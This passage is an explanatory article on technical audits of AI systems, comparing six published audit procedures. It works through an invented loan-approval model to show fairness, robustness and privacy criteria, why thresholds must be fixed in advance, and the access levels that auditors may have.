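# Technical audits of AI systems: their stages and the order in which they are done

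## What is a technical audit of an AI system?

A technical audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system's data, model and behaviour against stated criteria. At the end, the auditors report whether the evidence shows that the system meets those criteria. A bank might commission an audit of the model it uses to decide loan applications, or a hospital might commission one of the software it uses to read scans. The organisation whose system is audited is called the auditee. An audit has several stages, from agreeing the scope through inspection and testing to repairs, retests and a final statement, though their order differs between published procedures.

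Audits address unequal knowledge about AI systems. Developers know more about a system than the firm that buys it, and the firm knows more than its customers or its regulator, according to *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four British regulators coordinate their digital work. An auditor with the right skills can examine the system on behalf of those who cannot.

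Auditing is much older than AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin for "a hearing", from the time when Roman officials examined spoken accounts, and dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited statements. Safety inspectors adopted the method for workplaces. Social scientists, however, use the word for a field experiment in which they vary one characteristic and observe the effect. In the best-known case, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names, and résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. AI auditors have borrowed from all of these traditions, which helps to explain why they disagree about what counts as an audit.

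### Tests, evaluations and audits

A test is one measurement, such as the share of applicants that a loan model approves. An evaluation is a set of measurements that together describe how a system behaves. Auditors run evaluations during an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal on what evaluation reports should contain, uses the word for this assessment of the model. An audit adds a criterion, which is a stated requirement with a threshold, and a conclusion that someone is accountable for. For example, an approval rate of 45% can pass or fail only after someone has written down which rates are acceptable.

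Most definitions of an AI audit require criteria to evaluate the system against. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) has a similar definition but also requires independence, whereas Cen and Alur count a company's examination of itself as an audit. According to the DRCF, an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice".

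By that measure, much of what researchers call auditing falls short. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. It found 33 different qualities being assessed, while fewer than 5% of the publications referred to an established standard or certification, and it concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. The finding applies more to the research literature than to commercial practice. Nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed a method instead of applying one, and the paper cautions that its search may under-represent work from industry.

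Specialists have not settled the vocabulary, so a customer learns very little from a bare claim that someone has "audited" a system. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, so most technical audits would not be audits under ISO usage. The paper uses the word anyway because the scientific literature does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for the examination of the technology and calls the combination of technology and process "assurance". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation from verification, which it defines as confirming that a specific claim is true, and treats an audit as a systematic assessment that may include both. The US standards agency, NIST,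 was still inviting comments on how to define "testing" and "evaluation" when it announced the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

### Technical audits and governance audits

A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures, for example by checking who approved the model, what policy governs its use, and whether a person reviews the refusals. Mökander makes the same distinction between process-oriented audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the system's properties and capabilities.

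The DRCF further divides the technology side into an "empirical audit", which measures a system's effects using only its inputs and outputs, and a "technical audit", which examines its data, source code and method. The wider sense of "technical audit" covers both, because both produce evidence about the system itself. The difference still matters, since an empirical audit can show that something is wrong with the outputs but generally not why.

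The DRCF gives the example of a platform that uses an algorithm to moderate hate speech. Governance auditors would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the law and check which posts go to a human moderator. Empirical auditors would create simulated users, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material, and check whether the system handled each correctly. Auditors examining how the system was built would review the training data, the quantity that the developers told the algorithm to optimise, and the performance measures that the developers relied on.

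Brundage and colleagues think a technical audit is not enough by itself, at least for the companies that build the most capable models. They warn of "abstraction error", the mistake of judging a part in isolation and taking the result for the whole, and they want auditors to examine the company's safety decisions and information security too. Davis and colleagues make a similar argument using an example from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The contributing causes included a software update that nobody had reviewed adequately and pilots who had not learned to counter the resulting errors. A test of the software alone would have missed the pilots' training. Davis and colleagues also criticise a study that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma but measured only the model.

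These reasons justify adding a governance audit, but they do little to justify dropping the technical one. A lender can follow all its written policies and still use a model that rejects people who would have repaid, and only measurement will reveal this. Mökander himself concludes that workable procedures need elements of both.

### Who carries out audits

Internal teams do much of the auditing. They usually have access to whatever they need, and Benbouzid and colleagues credit them with encouraging developers to keep documentation. But they have a conflict of interest when it comes to exposing weaknesses. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the audits in their review took an internal approach, and that over half of the publications did not specify an auditor's role.

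Hired outside firms are more independent of the auditee, although the auditee often pays them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would reduce this financial dependence. The law sometimes requires an outside auditor. According to Cen and Alur, New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for bias before first use and every year afterwards, and a summary must be made public.

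Regulators have legal powers that a hired firm lacks. Britain's competition authority, for example, can demand data and code from businesses. When Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel-booking site Trivago, it found that they favoured hotels paying Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates.

Researchers and journalists also examine systems without the auditee's consent. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos to find out what the recommendation algorithm inferred about them. The news organisation ProPublica compared the reoffending risks predicted by an American court tool with whether people actually reoffended over two years. These investigators have no obligations to the auditee, but they seldom see inside the system, and the DRCF heard that some risk legal sanctions for collecting data from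 websites automatically.

The usual labels for these auditors are unreliable because papers define them differently. Cen and Alur call a hired firm "external" and keep "third-party" for those whom the auditee did not hire, including regulators and journalists. Benbouzid and colleagues apply "third-party" to any independent auditor with inside access and propose "black box audit" for cases where the auditor sees only what a customer sees. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profit organisations does not conventionally count as an audit. Asking who paid the auditor and what the auditor could see is safer than relying on the label. More independent auditors tend to have less access, so auditors have to settle the access level, meaning how much of the system they may see or use, before they start.

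### What auditors examine

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) lists three parts of an algorithm that an auditor can inspect: the data, the model and the development process. For a lender, the data would be past loan applications and their outcomes. The model is the mathematical object that developers fitted to those data, including its parameters (the internal numbers set during training) and its objective function (the quantity that training is meant to improve). The development process covers design choices, documentation, infrastructure and borrowed software libraries. In the 1980s and 1990s, when most AI consisted of expert systems with hand-built knowledge bases, quality checks dealt with the model and its development. The move to machine learning made data a separate source of risk.

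The fourth is the deployed system, which consists of the model together with the application form, the other software and the loan officers around it. Not all of this will be available in every case. Benbouzid and colleagues tested their procedure on a close-to-market tool that recommends settings for a safety component. They could not obtain the actual data or all the models from its development, because some of them were no longer accessible.

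Koshiyama and colleagues organise the testing around four properties. Robustness is the system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways, including through deliberate tampering. Privacy is its ability to keep personal or confidential data from leaking. Fairness means that it does not treat individuals or groups unjustly, and there are several competing measures of this. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for the system's outputs in terms that people understand.

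Auditors give the four properties unequal attention. In the review by Davis and colleagues, 69% of the publications assessed technical performance, 48% robustness and 31% fairness. Neither privacy nor explainability appeared by name among the ten most common qualities, though transparency, which is closely related to explainability, came second at 57%. The properties are also interdependent. Koshiyama and colleagues note that reducing a measured bias may lower accuracy, and that making a model easier to explain may affect its privacy.

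### An invented loan model

A lender might use a model to predict whether an applicant will repay. Developers train such a model on past applications with known outcomes, called training data, by adjusting its parameters until its predictions fit those outcomes. A flexible enough model can nearly memorise the training data, so its success on that data reveals little about how accurate it will be for new applicants. Developers therefore set aside some records, called held-out data, and use them only for testing.

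The model gives each applicant a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. The lender sets a decision threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. The threshold is as much a business choice as a technical one, and changing it can change who is approved even if the model stays the same.

The true positive rate is the model's approval rate among people who repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among people who do not. Lowering the threshold adds approvals and removes none, so neither rate can fall. A lender that wants to reach more good borrowers will normally have to accept more bad loans. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which means approving people who repay and refusing people who do not.

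Suppose auditors run the model on 1,000 held-out applicants whose repayment outcomes the lender already knows. Of these, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 560 | 120 | 680 |
| Did not repay | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| Approved by the model | 480 | 90 | 570 |
| Approved, and repaid | 448 | 84 | 532 |
| Approved, but did not repay | 32 | 6 | 38 |
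| Refused, though they repaid | 112 | 36 | 148 |
| Refused, and did not repay | 208 | 74 | 282 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% | 78.2% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 79% | 81.4% |

The rates have different denominators, which are easy to mix up. Group B's approval rate is 90 out of 200 applicants. Its true positive rate is 84 out of the 120 who repaid, and its false positive rate is 6 out of the 80 who did not. Its accuracy is the sum of the 84 correct approvals and the 74 correct refusals, divided by 200, or 79%.

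A lender that approved everybody would be right 68% of the time, because 680 of the 1,000 applicants repaid, so the model's overall accuracy of 81.4% is a gain of 13.4 percentage points. The overall figure is close to group A's because four-fifths of the applicants are in group A. It doesn't show the difference in true positive rates. Among people who repaid, the model refuses one in five in group A and three in ten in group B. The false positive rate is also lower in group B, so the model approves a smaller share of applicants there, both among those who repay and among those who don't.

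Real lenders rarely have data this clean. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a test set of past borrowers leaves out everyone it turned away.

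## In what order do published procedures put the stages?

No order has become standard. *Audit Cards* compared influential laws, standards and company policies on the most capable models, and found that they consistently require an assessment but do not consistently specify when, how or by whom it should be done. Commercial practice offers little guidance because specialist audit firms do not publish their methods, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). TÜV Austria, an inspection and certification company, has published a summary of its procedure for machine learning, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that auditors cannot use it because the full catalogue is not public.

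Six published procedures are detailed enough to compare. The order of stages differs among them, partly because the procedures are meant for different auditors, who start work at different points in a system's life.

### Starting before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, describes a procedure for a company's own auditors to use before a product's launch. Its five stages are, in order, scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

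In the scoping stage, the product team hands over its project proposal and confirms which ethical principles it is following. The auditors ask what the system is for and whom it might harm, look at similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They should have very little contact with the system at this stage.

Mapping comes before testing. The auditors find out who built which part of the system, interview the engineers, and draw a map of it and its development. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail, and rank those failures for later testing.

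Next the auditors collect artifacts, the documents and files that serve as evidence. They work from a checklist of what should exist, including a datasheet, which describes how the developers obtained the data, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use, performance and limits. If something is missing, the auditors may write it themselves or have the product team write it.

In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs designed to trigger the failures they ranked highest. They then rate each risk by combining its likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, judged in the earlier stages. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the principles confirmed at the start. This stage produces a summary report and a mitigation plan, which the auditors and engineers write together.

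Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented products. The first is a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. During mapping, the auditors foresee that it may fail for people whose expressions differ from the norm, such as some autistic people. They then learn from the datasheet that 78% of the people in the training images were 45 or younger. Testing finds worse performance for under-represented groups, and the plan is to retrain the model on more varied faces before launch. The second product screens reports of child abuse, where a mistake could separate a family or leave a child in danger. That audit might end with the company cancelling the project.

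Cancellation is a realistic outcome only because the audit starts so early. The procedure is weaker on criteria, because Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal performance is close enough only at the mitigation plan, after everyone has seen the results.

### Adapting IT and financial audits

Benbouzid and colleagues took their three phases (planning, fieldwork and reporting) from ISACA, a professional association whose framework many IT auditors use. They wanted companies to be able to fit machine learning into their existing audits.

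During planning, the auditors read any previous audit reports and place the system on a life cycle with four steps: specifying the problem, managing the data, managing the model, and deployment. They choose which steps to examine, select risk questions for those steps from a European Commission checklist, and write a plan for the fieldwork. In the fieldwork, they collect the developers' documents and, where they have access, run experiments to check what the documents claim. Compliance tests compare the system with its own specification, and custom tests cover matters that the developers overlooked. The auditors then write a report that gives the results, recommends mitigations and sets the trigger for the next audit, which could be a date, a move to a new setting or a build-up of complaints. After trying the procedure, Benbouzid and colleagues concluded that auditors also need to check,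 before planning, whether there are enough records and access for an audit.

A procedure that Lam and colleagues proposed in 2024 is even closer to financial auditing. According to *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025), the auditors agree the scope, then check the auditee's documents against published requirements, verify the evidence, publish a report and issue a certificate. Verification can consist of interviews and a review of existing bias tests, so the auditors may never run the model.

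*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also borrows from accounting, but its assessors begin by identifying who fills each of six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects. They interview these people about the whole life cycle, starting with whether AI was a better choice than the existing arrangement, and collect the data, code, models and documents. They then score the process and the outcome of each part of the life cycle separately, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the entire system one of four grades, one of which means only that the assessors did not have enough access to judge.

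### Continuing into repairs

Koshiyama and colleagues divide the work into development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The auditee carries out development, but they include it as a stage because auditors can check something at each step. For fairness, auditors can check how balanced the population is when the developers assemble the data, calculate measures of bias once the model produces outputs, and monitor those measures after deployment. During assessment, auditors evaluate the system's behaviour in as much depth as their access level allows. Mitigation improves the system, and assurance is the declaration that it now conforms to predetermined standards or regulations.

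*The argument for holistic AI audits*, on the OECD's website about AI policy, gives the same sequence but starts with triage. In triage, the auditors identify the system's context and risks and judge the quality of its documentation, which makes it a more natural first stage for an outside auditor. If the assessment then finds unequal outcomes between groups, the mitigation stage begins with a search for the cause, which determines the remedy. If one of the model's inputs is closely associated with group membership, the developers might remove it or reduce its influence. If the training data are unrepresentative, they might retrain the model on a more balanced sample.

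Several of Koshiyama's co-authors work for Holistic AI, a London firm that sells audits and supplied the diagram of the version with triage. They therefore have a commercial interest in a broad view of what auditors should do.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned another procedure that extends to repairs. Galdon Clavell, in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, submitted it in January 2023, and it represents the author's views, not necessarily the board's official position. It has five steps, the last of them optional:

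1. The auditors compile a model card and an inventory of existing documents, and use them to decide what to explore further.
2. They draw a system map, which places the model within the surrounding software and the decision process, and the developers complete and correct it.
3. They look for points at which bias could enter, from the choice of data about the world to the effects of the final decisions on it.
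4. They test for bias, by defining the groups that need protection, testing outputs, examining training data and calculating fairness measures.
5. They may carry out an adversarial audit of the live system, for instance with fake profiles, to find what the earlier steps missed and to check that the developers gave complete and accurate information.

Three kinds of report follow. An internal one records the problems and the repairs, a public one describes the system and the audit, and periodic ones cover later follow-ups. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that, because the method starts with an existing system, it does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist.

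### Working through a catalogue

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a catalogue of questions for auditing machine learning in government. Beckstrom's summary, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, covers governance first, then data, then model development. Auditors first ask whether the agency had a clear goal and whether anyone can maintain the model after the consultants leave, which takes little technical knowledge. They then examine the data, including whether the developers used the same records for training and testing. For model development, they check whether they could reproduce the model from its documentation, and may compare the model with alternatives.

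The catalogue sets a less fixed order than the other procedures. In the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Germany's audit office explains that auditors can use the accompanying spreadsheet to build a questionnaire for each audit. Britain's National Audit Office has since produced another catalogue with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. This second catalogue follows the life cycle more explicitly, from governance, data and model development to evaluation before deployment, control of changes and live operation.

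### The six procedures compared

| Procedure | Stages in order | Repetition | Choice of tests | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing, reflection | One pass before launch | Follows a ranking of possible failures | Joint plan at the end |
| Koshiyama and colleagues | Development (triage in another version), assessment, mitigation, assurance | One sequence, then monitoring | Depends on the property and the access level | A stage of the audit |
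| Benbouzid and colleagues | Planning, fieldwork, reporting | Continuous rounds | Compliance tests plus custom tests | Recommended in the report, due before the next round |
| Public auditors' catalogue | Governance, data, model development; evaluation and live operation in the newer version | Expectations for each part of the life cycle | Questions selected from a standard set | No separate stage |
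| Galdon Clavell | Model card, system map, points where bias enters, bias testing, optional adversarial audit, reports | Full audit, then periodic follow-ups | Selected after reading documents and interviewing developers | Auditors propose repairs and monitor them |
| *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* | Identifying people, interviews and artifacts, scoring, report | Ideally after each part of the life cycle | Standard scoring matrix | Recommendations, with a check at the next visit |

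The six procedures use different names for their stages but agree on much of the order. In all six, auditors look at documents or interview people before they test anything, and any final report comes after the tests. The procedures differ on repetition, the starting point, the choice of tests and where to put mitigation.

### One pass or a loop

In a single-pass audit, the auditors examine one version of the system, report on it and stop, so a customer or regulator knows which version the conclusion applies to. This matters most when the audit leads to a certificate, as in the procedure of Lam and colleagues.

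Benbouzid and colleagues want auditing to be a continuous loop because developers revise machine-learning systems quickly and repeatedly. They also found that an audit late in development raises the cost of compliance, since by then it is harder to trace a failure to its cause. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends an assessment after each part of the life cycle because problems are usually easier and cheaper to fix early.

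A loop can also run inside one audit. *WeAudit* (2025), a procedure that helps ordinary users look for harmful outputs from generative AI, consists of two loops. In one, users try prompts, inspect the results, reflect on them and try again. This suits a search for unknown problems because users can base each new prompt on earlier results. Auditors can combine the two designs by repeating steps during fieldwork and then freezing a version of the system for the final tests and report.

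### Data first or purpose first

The argument for beginning with data is that every test result depends on them. Koshiyama and colleagues list setting up the data and task as the first step of development, and the public auditors put data before the model.

Raji and colleagues begin with intended use and possible harm, because these determine what the auditors should look for. They observe that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours, with very different risks. Intended use also determines what counts as good data. In the invented loan example, group B makes up 200 of the 1,000 held-out applicants. Whether 20% is the right share depends on who applies to this lender, which can't be determined from the dataset alone.

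The case for putting purpose first is therefore stronger than the case for putting data first. This changes the data-first approach very little, since an auditor can usually establish the intended use from documents and interviews and then make data the first technical check. Investigators who work without the auditee's consent may have to begin with an even earlier stage. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a seven-stage model by Ojewale and colleagues that starts with the discovery of harms, which includes finding out that an organisation is using an AI system.

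### Fixed tests or tests of a claim

With a fixed list, audits are comparable and the organisations being audited know what to prepare for. The National Audit Office offers its catalogue to public bodies partly so that they know what its auditors will look for. The scoring matrix in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* is meant to suit any use of AI and weights its categories equally, so that different organisations face the same expectations.

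A fixed list can miss whatever is peculiar to one system. Benbouzid and colleagues note that there are more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning model, many of which contradict one another, and that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality will not reveal what the developers failed to consider. They favour having the developers first set out a structured argument for why the system is good enough to use. The auditors then challenge the argument's assumptions and evidence, and devise their own tests if necessary, though Benbouzid and colleagues accept that this makes audits harder to compare.

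Suppose the lender claims that, among people who will repay, its model treats both groups equally well. An auditor can test this by comparing the true positive rates, which are 80% for group A and 70% for group B, so the claim fails. An auditor using a standard list that covered only overall accuracy would have recorded 81.4% and missed the difference. But a lender that chose its own claims might not have made any about groups, and the auditor would then have compared them only if the standard list required it. A short standard list followed by tests of the auditee's claims would cover both cases.

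### Whether mitigation belongs to the audit

Galdon Clavell observes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions, monitor whether the auditee adopts them and report on the final results. The best reasons for this are that auditors who have traced a fault to its cause know a lot about how to correct it, and that a report that only lists faults does not help the people affected.

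Auditors who take part in repairs also see how an improvement was made. *The argument for holistic AI audits* gives the example of an employer whose hiring algorithm produces unequal recommendations. The employer adjusts the scores so that the groups look balanced. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits changing scores on the basis of protected characteristics, but an audit of outcomes alone would not reveal the violation.

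The main reason for keeping mitigation out of the audit is independence, since auditors who design a repair will later have to judge their own work. In Raji and colleagues' procedure, auditors and engineers can write the mitigation plan together because both work for the same company. Benbouzid and colleagues separate the roles more. Their auditors recommend measures and make sure the auditee has carried them out before the next round.

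Treating repair and retesting as separate tasks resolves part of this dispute. The auditee's engineers can repair the system without the auditors' help. But the repaired system differs from the one the auditors tested, so someone has to retest it before making claims about the new version, and this retesting is audit work under any of these models.

### Reasons for any order

Tests that leave the system unchanged do not affect one another. Auditors could run a robustness test and a fairness test on the same frozen loan model in either order, or in parallel, and get the same results. Any prescribed order therefore needs a justification, and so far the justifications rest more on argument than on evidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, for example, acknowledges that a true test of its effectiveness would require a randomised study over several years, and nobody has done one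 yet.

The strongest justification is that a later result may depend on an earlier one. If a data check revealed that some of the 1,000 held-out applicants had also been in the loan model's training data, the model's measured accuracy of 81.4% could be too high, and the auditors would have to repeat their tests on clean records. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which deals with AI built into the operating systems of personal devices, explicitly requires auditors to record which data sources and tools the AI could reach before interpreting their tests. Otherwise they might credit an assistant with protecting a user's email when it had no access to the email.

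Doing quick checks first can also spare auditors longer tests. Suppose checking the lender's records takes one day, a robustness test takes 20, and there is a one-in-four chance that the records will prove unusable and make the test worthless. Doing the check first takes 16 days on average, because the auditors go on to the test only three times in four. Doing it last always takes 21. The average saving is the length of the later test multiplied by the chance that the check rules it out, so the order hardly matters if the check almost never finds anything. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) applies this logic to AI companions, chatbots that make claims about themselves to their users. Auditors compare those claims with the system's logs. They go on to an optional further step only if they find that a mechanism behind a claim did not run. In that step, they examine what the design would have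 done with fixed inputs.

Finally, auditors should use early findings to direct later effort. Financial auditors do this routinely, using planning and risk assessment to determine the nature, timing and extent of the procedures that follow (*FinancialAuditBench*, 2026). In the loan example, the gap in true positive rates would lead auditors to examine the 36 applicants in group B whom the model refused although they repaid. A poor early ranking of risks, however, can lead auditors to look in the wrong place. Raji and colleagues note that critics have faulted purely risk-based governance for failing to anticipate the most serious effects of new technology, including the role of big data and algorithms in the 2008 financial crisis. Raji and colleagues therefore have auditors ask open "what if" questions alongside the formal risk analysis, and revise the list of possible failures after seeing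 the test results.

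## What has to be settled before testing starts?

During scoping, the auditors and the auditee agree what the audit will examine and which results will count as a pass. These decisions have a natural order, starting with the system's intended use. For example, auditors cannot say how much access they need until they know which claims they will test. In practice, access is often settled first. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) observe that auditees mostly provide data on their own terms, not according to what the audit requires.

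### Intended use and possible harm

Auditors begin by describing the system's inputs and outputs, who acts on the outputs, and what the auditee intends the system for. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting this information from a questionnaire or from interviews with staff. For the invented lender, the description might be that the model scores applications for personal loans and the lender approves everyone at or above the decision threshold. Auditors should also list what the model is not for, such as mortgages, because the audit will provide no evidence about those uses.

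The auditors then list who could be harmed and how. The lender's model could reject applicants who would have repaid, or approve applicants who then fall into debt. It could also reveal personal information about past customers whose records the developers used for training, even if those customers never apply again. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to help with this step, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. The list should include foreseeable misuse. In the photo-booth smile detector example, the auditors note that somebody might treat a smile as proof of happiness.

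### Ranking the risks

The list of risks is usually too long to test in full. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, from an audit firm, divides AI risks into ten categories and 70 subcategories, each narrow enough to test with a single procedure. A comprehensive audit typically covers about 10 to 30 of the subcategories. That range comes from the firm's own work on more than 50 systems, so other auditors may work differently.

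A common way to choose which risks to test is to multiply each risk's severity by its likelihood. Using scales of one to five, the lender's auditors might score unequal refusal rates between groups at 16 (4 × 4), decisions that change with small errors in stated income at 12 (3 × 4), exposure of past customers' records at 8 (4 × 2), and loans to people who cannot repay at 6 (3 × 2). If they had time for only three tests, they would drop the last. The likelihoods are guesses at this point, and multiplication gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5), so it is sensible to keep any risk with the highest severity on the list, whatever its total.

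### From a risk to a testable claim

Before testing starts, the claim being audited must be specific enough to test, which "the model is fair" is not. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) says that a robustness claim should identify the system or component, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptance criterion. The conditions matter because a model that copes with one kind of change may fail under another. For example, an image classifier that tolerates random noise may fail on images taken in fog. Claims about other properties, such as fairness, can be specified with the same four parts. Lam and colleagues say that auditors must also be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from evidence they can obtain.

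For the loan model, the auditors might write three criteria before anyone runs it on the 1,000 held-out applicants:

1. **Fairness.** At the lender's current decision threshold, the impact ratio on the held-out applicants is at least 0.80. The impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group.
2. **Robustness.** When the auditors raise or lower each held-out applicant's stated income by 5%, at random, the model's accuracy is at least 78%.
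3. **Privacy.** A membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data, is right no more than 55% of the time on an equal mix of training and held-out records. Pure guessing would be right half the time.

The 0.80 follows the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US agencies apply to hiring. The 78%, the 55% and the choice of measure are judgements. Accuracy, for instance, gives equal weight to refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one. Raji and colleagues regard the balance between two such errors as a question of values, which nobody can answer without first stating the organisation's values.

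A criterion can also have several grades instead of a single pass mark. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* grades GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on how often it reveals an email address that someone has put into its context. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of the model revealing an address, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score and takes the worst, which gives the lowest grade, E. The average rate, 45%, would have hidden that the model revealed no addresses by default but about half of them after a single example. The cut-offs also depend on how the leak happens. The highest severity starts at 60% for data in the context but at 30% for data memorised in training, because no user knows that the memorised data are exposed.

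### Why the threshold has to come first

The loan model approves 45% of group B and 60% of group A, so its impact ratio is 0.75, below the 0.80 required by the first criterion. If the lender had not set the metric and threshold in advance, it could see this result and choose a threshold of 0.70. It could also use 0.80 but apply it to the true positive rates, where the ratio is 70/80, or 0.875. Either way, it could accurately report that the model passed, but the pass would not be good evidence of fairness. A pass is evidence only if an unfair model would probably have failed, and when the lender chooses the threshold or metric to fit the result, an unfair model passes as easily as a fair one.

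Having several measures to choose from makes this worse. If an unfair model has a one-in-five chance of passing each of five independent fairness measures, its chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this practice to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one looks statistically significant. It distinguishes between picking a convenient measure and picking convenient groups to compare, and it recommends defining the groups before analysing the data. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) calculated fairness under many combinations of design and evaluation choices for a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, and found that evaluation choices alone could produce very different scores for the same model.

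The Eticas example applies the firm's cut-offs, which Eticas calls a first calibration, to benchmark results that were already public. The grade of E therefore shows how the method works, but it is weaker evidence about the model than a grade from cut-offs fixed before the results were published.

A threshold fixed early can still be a poor one. For example, a lender could commit in advance to an impact ratio of 0.50. Lam and colleagues want the criteria to be standardised and public, which lets outsiders object to a low threshold. Auditors also should not ignore problems they did not anticipate. They can report an unexpected pattern as a finding, then write a criterion for it and test it on new applicants.

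### Freezing the version

Owotogbe and colleagues note that evidence can become outdated when the deployed model, the incoming data or the conditions of use change. Before testing, the auditors should therefore record what they are auditing and have the auditee keep it unchanged during the audit. For the lender, this means the model's parameters, the code that prepares each application, and the decision threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold halfway through the audit, the fairness and robustness results would apply to different systems.

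Auditors should also freeze the criteria and the test data. Eticas records which version of its taxonomy each audit used. It ran its leakage test under version 2.0.0 and had broadened and renamed the leakage risk by version 3.0.0, so a reader who looked it up in the current list would find a different definition.

### Seven levels of access

Koshiyama and colleagues define seven levels of access. Each level adds to the one before, so an auditor can also use all the tests from the lower levels.

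| Level | What the auditor has | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and interviews, but no use of the model | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| 2. Model | Outputs for made-up inputs | Inputs designed to cause errors | Attempts to infer personal data from outputs | Search for made-up cases that reveal bias | Which inputs affect the output most |
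| 3. Input | The real inputs used in training and validation | Artificial data that drift away from the real inputs | Membership inference | Differences in outcomes, such as the impact ratio | A simpler model that imitates the original |
| 4. Outcome | The true outcomes, such as who repaid | Whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed | Attempts to reconstruct training data | Differences in opportunity, such as true positive rates | Accuracy of explanations |
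| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change parameters | Stability when parameters change | Attempts to copy what the model does | Stability of bias measures | Stability of explanations |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective function, so the auditor can retrain the model | Stress tests | Attempts to extract the model itself | Trade-off between bias and the training objective | Complexity of the model |
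| 7. White box | Everything, including the type of model and its design | Review of how developers chose and validated the model | Full security evaluation | Review of model choice and development | Full documents and explanations specific to the model |

Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, describe the same seven levels but call them "phases", although they don't follow one another in time. An auditor can have level 4 access from the first day and may never get more.

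The lender's three criteria require level 4 because auditors can't calculate accuracy without knowing who repaid. The other two criteria, the impact ratio and membership inference, need only level 3. Koshiyama and colleagues also place credit scoring at level 4. In practice, auditors must also know which group each applicant belongs to, a requirement their levels leave out. The lender may not have recorded this, and Zaccour and colleagues point out that fairness research often assumes such data are available when in real audits they may not be.

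The quality of the data also matters. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor received either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or disguising details in individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase the error in even simple comparisons between groups. An access agreement should therefore specify how many records the auditors will get and how the auditee may alter them beforehand.

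### What queries alone cannot show

Auditors with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give five reasons why this is too little:

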